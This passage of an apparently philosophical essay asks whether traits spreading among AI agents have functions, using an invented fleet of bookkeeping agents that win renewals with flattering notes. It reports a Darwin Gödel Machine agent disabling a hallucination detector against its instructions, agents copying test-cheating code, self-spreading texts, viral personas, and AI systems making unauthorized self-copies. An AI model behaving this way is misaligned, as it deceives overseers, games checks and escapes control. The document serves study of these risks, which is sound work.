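|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no copying | No direct function | Function of winning renewals | At best a borderline function | Function, but a weak one |
| Separate machines, no copying | No direct function | No function | No function | Function, but a weak one |
| One model, gradient descent | Derived function at most | No function | Derived function at most | No function |

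None of the four philosophers discusses such agents, so these verdicts are inferred from their views. Under the shared budget, the note has no direct function by Millikan's definition, because no agent's habit is a copy of another's. It does have one by Garson's definition, because the agents are of the same type and every renewal uses money that could have kept another agent. This competition lowers the chance that managers renew an agent without the note from 64% to 57% as note-writers go from 20% to 44% of the fleet.

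Roloff's point about shrinking populations has less force here, because new agents keep the fleet at full size and the note's share more than doubles without copying. Garson describes synapse pruning similarly, as repeated rounds of growth and reduction. But past renewals do not explain why an agent built yesterday has just written its first note. If functions of this sort belong to individuals, as Roloff suggests, the note acquires its function only when it has helped that agent through a renewal, so two identical notes sent on the same day could differ in function.

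Appealing to derived functions works for the synapse but not for the note. The managers review their agents to keep good bookkeepers, so an agent could derive the function of keeping accurate books from that practice, but not the function of winning renewals by flattery.

The agents on separate machines are like rocks on a beach, so their notes have no function on Garson's view. On Bourrat's view the notes have a weak function, for the same reason that the desert plants' resistance to drought does. Garson's verdict is awkward because a note may sway its reader just as much as it would under a shared budget, and extend the agent's service by just as long. If the firms moved their agents to a hosting service where they competed for limited room, the notes could acquire a function on his view without working any differently. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions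 and Ecology*, also find it unclear whether ecosystems that outlast others meet Garson's conditions. His requirement may therefore exclude more than the rocks it was meant to exclude.

If each firm copied its agent whenever it opened a new branch, and agents with notes left more copies because they lasted longer, the note would have a direct function under Millikan's definition. It still would not have one under Garson's, as long as the firms had no resource in common.

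### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

In gradient descent, only one model exists at any time. The program calculates which change would reduce the error and makes it, without building several models and discarding the worse ones. Each version resembles the last because it was computed from it, which looks something like copying, but for Millikan, copying without selection is not enough to give something a function. Her example, which Roloff repeats, is the earth, whose position and motion in one year reproduce themselves in the next without having any function.

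Garson's remarks on Hebb's rule support the same conclusion. Under this rule, if one nerve cell frequently activates another, both change so that they are more likely to be active together in future. Garson holds that the rule alone creates no new functions, because nothing competes, though it may strengthen functions that already exist. In gradient descent, by contrast, the program strengthens a tendency because doing so reduces a measured error. But an effect can explain why something persists without any selection, as in the case of the single leaking hose.

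Rivals might still be found in two ways. The first is to look inside the model. Garson treats synapses in the brain as a population only when they compete for the same target. Similarly, two groups of weights might each be able to produce the end of a report, and training might strengthen one at the other's expense. Whether this happens in a particular model is an empirical question, and knowing that the developer used gradient descent does not answer it.

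The other possibility arises in reinforcement learning, which often uses gradient descent too. In a common form, the model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so one tendency can strengthen only if others weaken. This comes close to trial and error as Garson describes it. If the scores came from managers' decisions about renewal, a tendency to write notes could have the function of winning renewals on Garson's account, even though there was only ever one model.

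The two methods differ in whether the model's own writing affected its training. In the training on collected reports, the program compared the model's predictions with text that someone else had written, so no note by the model had yet succeeded or failed. In reinforcement learning, scores given to the model's own answers shaped it. A developer may also train twenty models and release the best, which adds a round of selection between models, whichever method was used to train them.

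Even without rivals, the note may have a derived function. The training program's purpose is to make the model predict its training text, and by doing this it produces the habit of writing notes. But the note's function would then be to match the reports, not to win renewals.

### How much selection is enough?

Even when everyone agrees that selection has occurred, it can be strong or weak. The philosopher John Matthewson argued in 2020 that this is a problem for the selected-effects account, because people usually speak as if a trait either has a function or does not. For example, nostril hairs keep out particles, and people without them would be slightly worse off, whereas people whose cells cannot move chloride properly across their membranes have cystic fibrosis. Selection has favoured both traits, but it has favoured chloride transport much more strongly. Matthewson sees no biological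 reason to set a threshold at any particular strength, and he suggests that functions may also come in degrees.

Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, answers that there is one principled threshold, which is that any selection at all is enough. Matthewson had rejected this because almost every feature must have helped some ancestor a little, which would produce a vast number of functions. Kingsbury replies that we can ignore most of them, just as we leave minor causes out of other explanations. Her threshold also still excludes familiar accidental benefits. For example, noses do not have the function of holding up glasses, since there were no noseless people who left fewer children because they could not wear glasses. She admits that much more work is needed to show that the threshold is in the right place.

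A habit with a tiny effect, such as putting the client's name in capitals, might raise an agent's chance of renewal from 60% to 60.1%. On Kingsbury's answer, this habit has the function of winning renewals just as fully as the note does. A conventional statistical test would need nearly four million agents in each group to detect the difference reliably, so a company might never find out that the habit helps. This doesn't refute her, since a function can exist without anyone knowing of it. Treating functions as a matter of degree would avoid giving the capitals the same status as the note, but then one has to explain how a trait can be only slightly supposed to do something.

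Competition also varies in strength. If the budget covered 990 of the 1,000 agents, they would still compete, but only weakly. On Kingsbury's answer, that is enough for the note to have a function if it affects which ten agents the managers drop. If the budget covered all 1,000, the agents would no longer compete for places.

### When past benefit is a poor explanation

A second doubt is about the claim that functions explain why traits exist, a main reason for accepting the account. Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that the claim holds only when selection works in a fairly uniform environment. Suppose zebra stripes reduce fly bites only because the flies have adapted to unstriped animals, which are the majority nearby. If striped animals became the majority, the flies would adapt to them instead, and stripes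 would attract bites. Saying that zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies would leave out the most important fact, that stripes were rare.

The Gouldian finch of northern Australia is a real example. Red-headed birds are aggressive and drive black-headed ones from nesting holes, but they also fight one another and spend less time on their young. The more red-heads there are, the worse they do, and the population settles at about one red-head to three black-heads. Winning nesting holes through aggression does not explain this ratio. If black-heads moved into a population made up only of red-heads, the red-heads would do worse than the black-heads until the population reached the same ratio. Their aggression would so have no selected-effect function, even though selection had produced the same mixture of birds.

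The renewal note could behave in the same way if managers grew tired of it. Suppose managers copy agents again, and renew 90% of note-writers when notes are rare but only 30% when every agent writes them, with the rate falling steadily in between. They always renew 60% of the other agents. The note-writers' share then settles at one half, where both kinds are renewed equally often. If only a few agents wrote notes at first, the share rose to one half because managers renewed note-writers more often than the others. If instead a new version of the model made every agent write notes, and a few then stopped, the share fell to one half because managers renewed note-writers less often. The two histories could produce identical fleets today, but the note would have the function of winning renewals only in the first.

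A changing environment causes similar trouble, even when the trait does not affect the environment. Christie and colleagues compare an organism whose reproductive output is 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad years with a cautious one whose output is always 0.71. The first has the higher average, 0.75. But growth multiplies from year to year, so over one good and one bad year the first line shrinks to 0.5 of its original size and the cautious line to about 0.504. Explaining why caution spreads requires both kinds of year, but Millikan's "Normal" conditions include only the circumstances in which a trait succeeded.

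These examples count against a stronger claim about explanation than the one Garson makes. He says a function is only part of why a trait exists at some frequency above zero. About 1% of male ruffs, a wading bird, look like females, and he thinks their unusual features have functions despite being so rare. Christie and colleagues reply that such a weak claim gives up the account's special advantage, because a part's contribution to keeping an organism alive also helps explain why the part exists. And in the finches, even the survival of the red-heads depends on the presence of black-heads.

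They think the problem is worst for signals, because senders and receivers adapt to each other. The selected-effects explanation works best when the receivers fail to adapt, as with an orchid that attracts male wasps by imitating a female. The renewal note is also a signal, and it spread through the original fleet at a constant rate only because the managers never learned to discount it. If they learn to, "the notes are there because they win renewals" may explain the first few months well but the later period poorly.

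## Selection by a designer and selection that no one controls

According to step 3 of the argument, no designer supplied a trait's function if no one controlled the selection behind it. But in the bookkeeping fleet people make every decision about which agents stay, and still nobody chose the notes. Whether anyone was in control depends on which of these questions one asks:

- Who decides which items to copy or keep?
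- Who sets the criterion for that decision?
- Did anyone's wish for the effect help to spread the trait?

The managers decide which agents to renew and copy, and they set good bookkeeping as the criterion. The notes spread because they raised a manager's opinion of an agent regardless of the state of its accounts, an effect no manager wanted. The rental company does want its agents renewed, but it didn't know about the notes, so its wish did not help them spread. A company that tested fifty notes and installed the best would have made the decision, set the criterion and wanted the effect.

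Selection is directed when someone sets the criterion and decides what to copy or keep. It is undirected when a trait spreads or lasts because of its effects, although no one chose it for those effects. Both can happen in the same population at once. The managers direct selection for accurate accounts, while selection for the notes is undirected. The question of control therefore applies to a particular trait and a particular effect, not to the fleet as a whole.

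### Darwin's breeders

Darwin drew a related distinction among people who breed animals. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 book on domesticated animals and plants, he calls selection "methodical" when a breeder sets out to change a breed to fit a standard fixed in advance. Selection is "unconscious" when people keep the animals they value most and destroy those they value less, with no thought of changing the breed. In the 1860 text of *On the Origin of Species*, he gives the example of a man who gets the best pointers he can and breeds from the best of those, but neither wishes nor expects to alter the breed. Darwin had no doubt that this practice would still alter the breed if it continued for centuries.

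The managers' selection is unconscious in Darwin's sense. They copy an agent because they need another and this one seems good, and they have no plan for what the fleet should be like in a year. Darwin's term means only that nobody planned the change in the breed. Someone may still have wanted the trait. If keen noses become more common among the pointer-keeper's dogs, that is because he likes dogs with keen noses.

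Some weeds are a closer parallel to the renewal note. In certain rice paddies, barnyard grass has come to look like rice because farmers who weed by hand pull up the plants they can tell apart from the crop. The farmers decide which plants survive and by what criterion, but they do not want grass that looks like rice. Such side effects are common. *Getting Back to Nature*, a 2019 review of how domesticated species return to the wild, attributes the changes of domestication both to deliberate selection and to effects that people did not intend.

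| Trait that spread | Who decided what to copy or keep? | Who set the criterion? | Did a wish for the effect help to spread it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of fifty tested notes | Rental company | Rental company | Yes |
| Keen noses in pointers | Keeper | Keeper | Yes |
| Renewal notes | Managers | Managers | No |
| Grass that looks like rice | Farmers | Farmers | No |

Darwin added that unconscious selection shades into methodical selection, so that only extreme cases are clearly distinct. The bookkeeping fleet could drift from the first to the second. A manager might notice that she likes agents that sign off warmly and start copying them for that reason. Or the rental company might discover that the notes raise its income and decide to keep the line that produces them. In either case, nobody would have written a note, but someone's wish for the effect would now help to keep the notes going.

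### Is design a kind of selection?

*Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson 2020) credits the French philosopher with an early version of the selected-effects account, published in 1899 and 1900. Goblot thought that natural selection tries out possibilities in reality, whereas an intelligent designer tries them out in thought and makes only the best. Design is then "a sort of selection, which operates between ideas", and differs from natural selection mainly in taking less time and fewer resources. In both cases, a thing's function is the advantage that led to it existing instead of an alternative.

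If Goblot is right, designers and evolution produce the same kind of function. It is then harder to see why a function should be any more the agent's own because no one designed it.

Garson thinks that Goblot uses "advantage" in two senses, expected and actual. When Samuel Henshall invented the twisted corkscrew in 1795, the first one had the function of opening wine bottles before it had opened any. Henshall chose the design for an advantage that he expected. Natural selection depends on advantages that have already occurred, and Garson remarks that an expected advantage is not a real one. A designer also doesn't have to compare alternatives. Garson borrows the philosopher William Wimsatt's point that a God who simply knew what to make would still make things with functions.

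Design and real selection can also occur together. When the rental company tests fifty notes, it runs real trials with real renewals, so the winning note has the kind of track record Garson requires, and the company also picked it for that effect. If someone at the company had instead thought up a note and installed it everywhere, the note would at first have had only the function its author intended. Garson's distinction between actual and anticipated advantages therefore differs from the distinction between undirected and directed selection. A trait can have a selected-effects function that a designer also wanted it to have.

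### Hendrycks on competition and selfish AI

The main dispute about who controls the evolution of AI systems began in 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour selfish AI. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) reasons that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies because natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development.

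Hendrycks uses three conditions from Lewontin to argue that natural selection applies to AI. The members of a population must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit those differences. AI development seems to meet these conditions, since there are many systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy some features more than others. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents for fear of losing to rivals, and he thinks these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Altruism evolves in animals when it helps relatives or when others return the favour, but he doubts that either mechanism will work between humans and far more capable AI systems.

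### Darwinian spaces and domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which locates an evolving population on several scales. Populations at one end of every scale are paradigm cases of natural selection, and others are more or less marginal. Marginal cases include empires, which can outgrow their neighbours without reproducing, and most computer viruses, which multiply without mutating. The bookkeeping fleet is close to the paradigm on some of the scales that Boudry and Friederich discuss and far from it on others.

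| Scale | Paradigm case | Bookkeeping fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional mutations | Nearly perfect, but edits and new lines in memory add variation |
| Smoothness of the "fitness landscape" | A small change in a trait makes a small difference to success | Possibly rough, since one changed word can alter what a model does |
| Specialized reproduction | Only some cells, such as eggs and sperm, pass traits on | Memory files pass the habit on, and the notes themselves do not |
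| Source of success | The individual's own features | Partly the note, partly luck |
| Route of inheritance | From a few parents | From one parent, unless someone pastes a line from one agent into another |
| Direction by intelligent agents | None | Managers choose agents but not notes |

Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important of these. Engineers can choose both which variations to try and which to keep. Choosing which to keep matters more, because a breeder can produce the traits she wants even when the variations are random. Lewontin's conditions include nothing about direction, so a population can fully satisfy them while someone steers it.

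They model steered evolution on domestication, which they define by human control of reproduction. By this standard, house cats are at best partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed on their own become feral. Not all biologists accept this definition. Spengler has a rival one, but Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely agree with a comment that it removes the distinction between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people, such as house mice.

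Dogs show why the distinction matters for Hendrycks's prediction. People have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from breeding, so selection favoured meek and obedient dogs, although all of Lewontin's conditions held. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses the broad meaning to show that AI development qualifies, but then infers selfishness from the effects of blind selection. Humans decide which AI systems to build, release and retire, and they try to remove deceitful ones, so selfishness should put a system at a disadvantage. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army might want lethal AI, just as some breeders wanted vicious dogs.

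Boudry and Friederich also do not think that market competition makes selection blind. Airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, and flying became safer. When the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works, but breeders got the animals they wanted for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's claim, that AI systems would probably come to strive for survival and dominance if they reproduced without supervision and competed for many generations.

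This is a good answer to Hendrycks for traits that people notice and care about, but it works less well for the renewal note, as one of Boudry and Friederich's own examples shows. They find it gratuitous to say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing irresistibly floppy ears, because the breeders' liking for floppy ears already explains why the genes spread. The notes can't be explained in the same way, since no manager was looking for agents that write them. Boudry and Friederich do find talk of manipulation useful for songs, rituals and superstitions that people pass on without thinking. A line of memory that managers copy unread is more like one of those than like a spaniel's ears. A domesticated fleet can therefore contain a trait that nobody selected on purpose, even though its managers fully control which agents reproduce.

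### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that in ecosystem scenarios even very simple replicating programs reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception.

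The three researchers also doubt that breeding AI would resemble breeding cattle. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect the farmers' ability to control them, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may affect control. Imperfect control of reproduction also favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For instance, if the rental company deleted every note containing the word "useful", notes that praised the agent in other words would take over. They therefore want humans to have complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

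In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes critics of his paper with Friederich. They object that anyone can cheaply copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and that many users, hobbyists and competitors then decide which versions do well. They think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its models may then select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry answers that all these people are still breeders. Most domestication happened through the separate and often unconscious choices of thousands of farmers and dog owners. A platform that selects for engagement does so because it wants engagement, just as tobacco companies wanted addictive cigarettes.

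Boudry published a shorter version of his case in PNAS in July 2026, arguing that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) responds that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, which is a poor way to find rare but catastrophic faults. Because the stakes are so high, they want regulators to act before the danger is obvious. In another post, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that breeders will see only outward behaviour, but points out that this was true of all breeding until recently. He also denies that a language model can deceive in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings belongs to a lineage that spread because the deception worked, whereas a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

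The two sides disagree less about who controls reproduction now than the tone of their exchange suggests. Boudry says that humans control it, and that AI has been under total domestication for as long as it has existed. Müller and colleagues do not claim that uncontrolled evolution has begun. They point to AI systems that have copied themselves without explicit prompting, and to others that made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They say this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but that it opens a route to the ecosystem scenario.

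Boudry also assumes that whoever selects a trait values it, which is true of floppy ears and engagement but not of the renewal notes. His claim about propagation is false of the bookkeeping agents, because the managers copy the memory of agents whose notes have impressed them. Müller and colleagues had rare disasters in mind when they made their remark about outward behaviour, but it applies here too. Managers who judge an agent partly by its reports, and seldom open the ledgers, will select for reports that impress them.

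### A market, an environment without a goal, and a model in training

In a market, many buyers choose and none of them plans the result. Suppose a thousand firms each prefer agents that reply within a minute. Soon nearly all agents reply quickly, though no firm set out to change the market. Each firm got an effect it wanted, so quick replies are like the pointers' keen noses. If the same firms were each swayed by a flattering note, the notes would have spread without anyone wanting that effect. The number of buyers makes no difference in either case. Boudry is therefore right that having many selectors does not make selection blind, but selection by humans is not always directed.

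An unwanted result can also come about without having a function. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of twenty agents that did arithmetic and differed only in their instructions. Altered copies of successful agents replaced those that went bankrupt. When agents paid for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, the average length of an answer fell from 309 tokens to 160 over 25 rounds, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The market did not reward accuracy, but wrong answers did not help agents survive either. Accuracy fell because short answers helped agents survive, and this model makes more mistakes when it writes less. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* brevity and only selection *of* inaccuracy, so only brevity has a function here. The selection for brevity was directed, since the experimenters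 had set the price on tokens.

A designer can also build an environment without setting a goal in it. In Tierra, a digital world that Boudry describes, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, along with parasites that lived off those parasites. The designer wrote the rules of this world and could have switched it off, but nobody picked which programs to copy or ranked them by any standard. A wish to see something evolve would not explain why parasites in particular did. Tierra is therefore the clearest case of undirected selection among the examples here.

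The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, falls between these two kinds of selection. Müller and colleagues think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that success on coding tests largely determines which agents reproduce, and that humans chose the tests. If the agents also took over the choice of tests, their evolution would be neither domesticated nor blind. Boudry and Friederich expect that highly capable AI systems would plan their own development in this way. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the term "agent-directed evolution" for a milder version, in which agents control how much effort goes into searching for improvements. Step 3 does not cover such cases, because the agents, rather than an outside designer, control the selection.

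The remaining case is a model whose behaviour during training affects which of its behaviours the training preserves. The developer sets the test and decides what to reinforce, but can only reinforce answers the model gives. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models beliefs that have both a test score and a true value, and finds that repeated testing can make deceptive beliefs universal in a population. Such a developer wanted good behaviour but selected for passing the test, much as the managers wanted good bookkeeping but selected for a good impression.

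A model that understood the test might also pass it on purpose, to keep other tendencies from being trained away. Boudry and Friederich object that such a plan presupposes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. Garson's point about the corkscrew matters more for the question of function, since a model that gives the expected answer because it foresees the result is acting on an anticipated advantage. Its habit gets a selected-effects function only if earlier answers of that sort helped preserve the habit in competition with others. The renewal note requires no foresight, since the agents that write it need not know that anyone decides on renewals.

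### Control as a matter of degree

People can control a population to different degrees. They may make all of the copying decisions or only some, use a precise or vague criterion, and see much or little of what they are choosing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the contrast between breeders and ecosystems will be of little use to regulators until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

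Whether people chose a trait for its effect can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the rental company tells a random half of the managers that the notes come from a line in memory and are no guide to the quality of the work. The other managers still renew 90% of note-writers and 60% of the rest. If the informed managers renew 60% of both groups, the notes' advantage depended on managers not knowing where the notes came from. If they still renew 90% of note-writers, they evidently like the notes for their own sake, as breeders like floppy ears. If they renew 70% of note-writers, a third of the notes' advantage remains, and it would be reasonable to call the selection partly directed. Like the experiment of deleting lines from memory, this test gives only indirect evidence about the period when the notes were spreading.

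Read literally, step 3 does not apply to the bookkeeping fleet, because the managers control which agents to keep and copy. The step needs to be about the trait instead. If a trait spread because of an effect, and nobody chose it for that effect, then no designer supplied the corresponding function. The renewal note and the parasites in Tierra meet this condition, but the best of fifty tested notes does not. Where people partly wanted the effect, the conclusion holds only in part.

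In this form, the step does not require AI systems to escape or copy themselves, so the argument does not depend on whether Boudry or his critics are right about how soon that might happen. But it also establishes less, because human purposes helped produce the function even though nobody intended it. The notes work only because managers want good bookkeepers and mistake the notes for a sign of one. The argument does not excuse the company either. Bryson, in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to biological metaphors for engineered systems because people have a different kind of responsibility for what they engineer than for true evolution. The rental company built the agents, let them edit their own memory and allowed managers to copy the result, so it can be answerable for the notes even though it did not choose them.

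## What has been observed in populations of AI agents

Step 1 of the argument holds that in some populations of AI agents, traits spread or last because of what they do. The bookkeeping fleet is invented, so it can't show that such populations exist. Four real cases come closer. In each of them something became common among AI agents or personas, but a trait can become common without any selection for its effects. If a company noticed renewal notes all over its fleet, it would have to consider at least five other explanations:

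- The underlying model may write notes by default. The company could check by looking at agents fresh from the same model, which no manager has reviewed.
- The notes may have spread alongside some other useful line in memory. Deleting one line at a time would reveal this.
- The notes may have spread by luck, especially in a small fleet. If the company restarted the fleet several times, luck would favour the notes in only some of the runs.
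- Agents may imitate any note they come across. To find out, the company could show agents identical notes and say that some had failed to win a renewal.
- One enthusiastic manager may be responsible for most of the copying. In that case, the notes should stop spreading when she goes on leave.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The most complete family tree comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose status Boudry disputes with Müller and colleagues. The system started with one simple coding agent, built around a language model whose weights never changed. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent read its own test logs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code, which produced a new agent. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code.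 An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its score and fell with the number of its existing offspring.

On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent solved 50.0% of the test tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer models do far better, but the relevant comparison here is within one lineage. When the system kept only its latest working agent, it improved less, because one bad change held back every later agent. This suggests that having many agents to choose from contributed to the improvement.

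The archive keeps every working agent, so none outlasts another. Agents compete to become parents, and a round that goes to one agent is unavailable to the others. This satisfies Millikan's requirement of copying, and Garson could treat the limited number of rounds as a common resource.

The way agents edit files is plausibly a trait with a function. The original agent could only overwrite a whole file. One descendant gave itself a command that replaces a single passage, and many later agents descend from it. Other agents tried to make finer edits in other ways, with very different results. However, each new agent inherits all of its parent's code, so a useless change can spread along with a useful one. The scores measure whole agents, so they do not show which changes caused the improvement. The improvement also appeared when the agents ran on a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which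 the original solved 19.0% of tasks and the best descendant 59.5%.

The designers directed the selection by choosing the tests and fixing the rule for picking parents, which the agents could not alter. The agents chose which features to try based on the benefit they expected. A new feature therefore starts out like Henshall's corkscrew, with a function that comes from someone's plan, and acquires a track record only when the descendants that inherit it do well.

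A separate run produced a result more like the renewal note. The model sometimes wrote out imaginary results from tools it had never used. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues had the agents record a marker whenever a tool really ran. A program then searched the model's own text for these markers, as a sign that the model was imitating a tool. After only two changes in its lineage, one agent removed the code that recorded the markers and got a perfect score, although its instructions said to leave the markers alone. This stopped the program from detecting imaginary results without fixing the problem.

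Nobody running the experiment wanted an agent that disabled the detector. If the trait had spread because it earned high scores, the selection for it would have been undirected from the researchers' point of view, even though they controlled every rule. But one high score is not a history of selection, so removing the markers would have the function of earning high scores only after the system had picked agents as parents because of that trait.

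Later systems change the rules of selection. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. A trait could then spread by helping later generations, even if it did little for the first agent that had it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that another successor, Hyperagents, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, so its designers no longer fix every rule by which its agents change.

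### Texts that agents pass on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied texts that lead an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. In one set of tests, six coding agents worked on a shared project, and one had such a text in its instructions. In another, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. A text could therefore reach a third agent only if the second agent had saved it.

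The researchers bred these texts to spread. For the tests in pairs, a language model wrote nine candidates, and a program scored how well each one spread over two meetings. The model then rewrote the best three, and the cycle continued for up to about 14 generations. This was directed selection, because the researchers set the score and wanted the texts to spread.

In the same study, agents that had saved a text in the file that supplied their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it elsewhere did so in only 17%, usually because they never tried. Similarly, in the bookkeeping fleet, a line about closing notes would have little effect in a file that agents rarely open.

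Many of the successful texts shared themes such as consciousness, persistence and science fiction, whatever idea they carried. These themes came mostly from the language model that wrote the texts, rather than from selection for themes that help texts spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues asked the same model for new texts and counted the themes before any selection. Consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the unselected texts and 99% of the selected ones, and a science-fiction theme about aligning "nodes" appeared in 86% and 79%. A theme of approaching unity fell from 50% to 14% after selection. The wording of the request also affected the themes, since consciousness and persistence appeared in only 53% of texts when the researchers removed hints about them.

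The researchers then removed the themes from successful texts and tested the texts again. Texts carrying harmful ideas generally spread less well without the themes, although one did better. Removing the themes usually made little difference to texts that asked for a specific action. The themes seem to give some texts an advantage, but this advantage does not explain why the themes are common, so on Millikan's definition they do not have the function of spreading the text. They could have that function on a causal-role theory, where function depends only on what the themes contribute now.

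There is stronger evidence that requests for exact copying have a function. Without them, agents retold the message in their own words, and its content drifted. Texts that carried an ideology scored higher when their content stayed intact, and the breeding process produced texts that asked for word-for-word copies. It would still be worth checking how often unselected texts make the same request.

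In another test, the researchers stopped rewriting the texts and left any changes to the agents. They ran four texts through 20 successive meetings, with 20 pairs of agents at each stage, and only texts that had got into a new agent's files went on. All four texts survived, two of them mostly unchanged. The others accumulated changes, such as a softer tone or a list of the agents that had passed the text on. When they tested the surviving texts again with 50 pairs, some of the changed versions spread better than the originals.

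Nobody had picked those versions or asked for those changes, so this test comes closer than the breeding did to the undirected selection in Tierra. Chance can easily make a version common among 20 pairs, but the second round of testing makes luck a less likely explanation. However, the researchers did not test each change separately, so some may have spread only because they accompanied others. They also deleted all the agents' other files between meetings, which made inheritance much simpler than it would be in ordinary use.

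### Personas that users pass on

Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that similar themes had appeared in the AI personas that Adele Lopez documented in 2025. These personas claimed to be self-aware, wrote at length about spirals and recursion, and often had their users post manifestos online. Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She guessed the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

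Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025. A few appeared over the next few months, then the number surged at the start of April. The cases subsided after 7 August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of them.

Users passed on short prompts meant to call up a persona of this type in a new conversation, and longer descriptions that let a particular persona continue elsewhere, even on another company's model. Lopez tried a few of the short prompts on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. The conditions for selection were present, because prompts varied, people copied them, and a persona that urged its user to post would tend to leave more copies than one that didn't.

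The timing, however, suggests a common source. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March, a few days before the surge, and Lopez thinks the update most likely triggered it. She also thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced such personas without being asked to. If she is right, many of the personas were similar because the same model produced them, not because they were copied from earlier ones.

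Human enthusiasm may explain much of the rest. People who believed they had awakened a conscious being had their own reasons to tell others. If they shared prompts because they liked the personas, the prompts spread much as floppy ears did among spaniels. We can't tell from Lopez's cases how much each factor contributed, because they include only people who posted publicly. To find out, someone would need to trace which prompts were derived from which and compare those that spread with those that didn't.

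In one episode that resembles a renewal, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users campaigned for its return, and the company restored it within days. Whatever users valued in the model evidently helped keep it in service. But this was one decision about one model, made in response to customers who knew what they were asking for.

In 2026, a follow-up to Lopez's work used parasitology to predict how the personas should change under strong selection. It treated the underlying pattern of text as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. Biological parasites tend to specialize in one route to new hosts, and the harm they do depends partly on that route. Under strong selection, personas should likewise split into strains that spread by different routes, appeal to different people and do different amounts of harm. If the personas still had the same themes and the same sort of users in late 2026, that would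 be evidence against strong selection. Personas that combined many routes would count against the comparison with parasites.

When Lopez returned to her original cases in December 2025, only about half were still active. Testing the prediction would require comparing the surviving personas with one another. The decline is not a test, because selection can be strong in a shrinking population.

### Cheating that spreads among teammates

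The best evidence about imitation comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade them to trick the test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent might write a program that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass.

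Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs. In most experiments, the record also showed whether an automatic check had accepted each program. After seeing a cheating program that the check had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

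Vaid tested whether acceptance mattered by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. The odds that an agent would copy the cheat were about 22 times higher when the record showed an acceptance than when it showed no verdict, a rejection or a reversed acceptance. Most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance only reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw those cheats then cheated.

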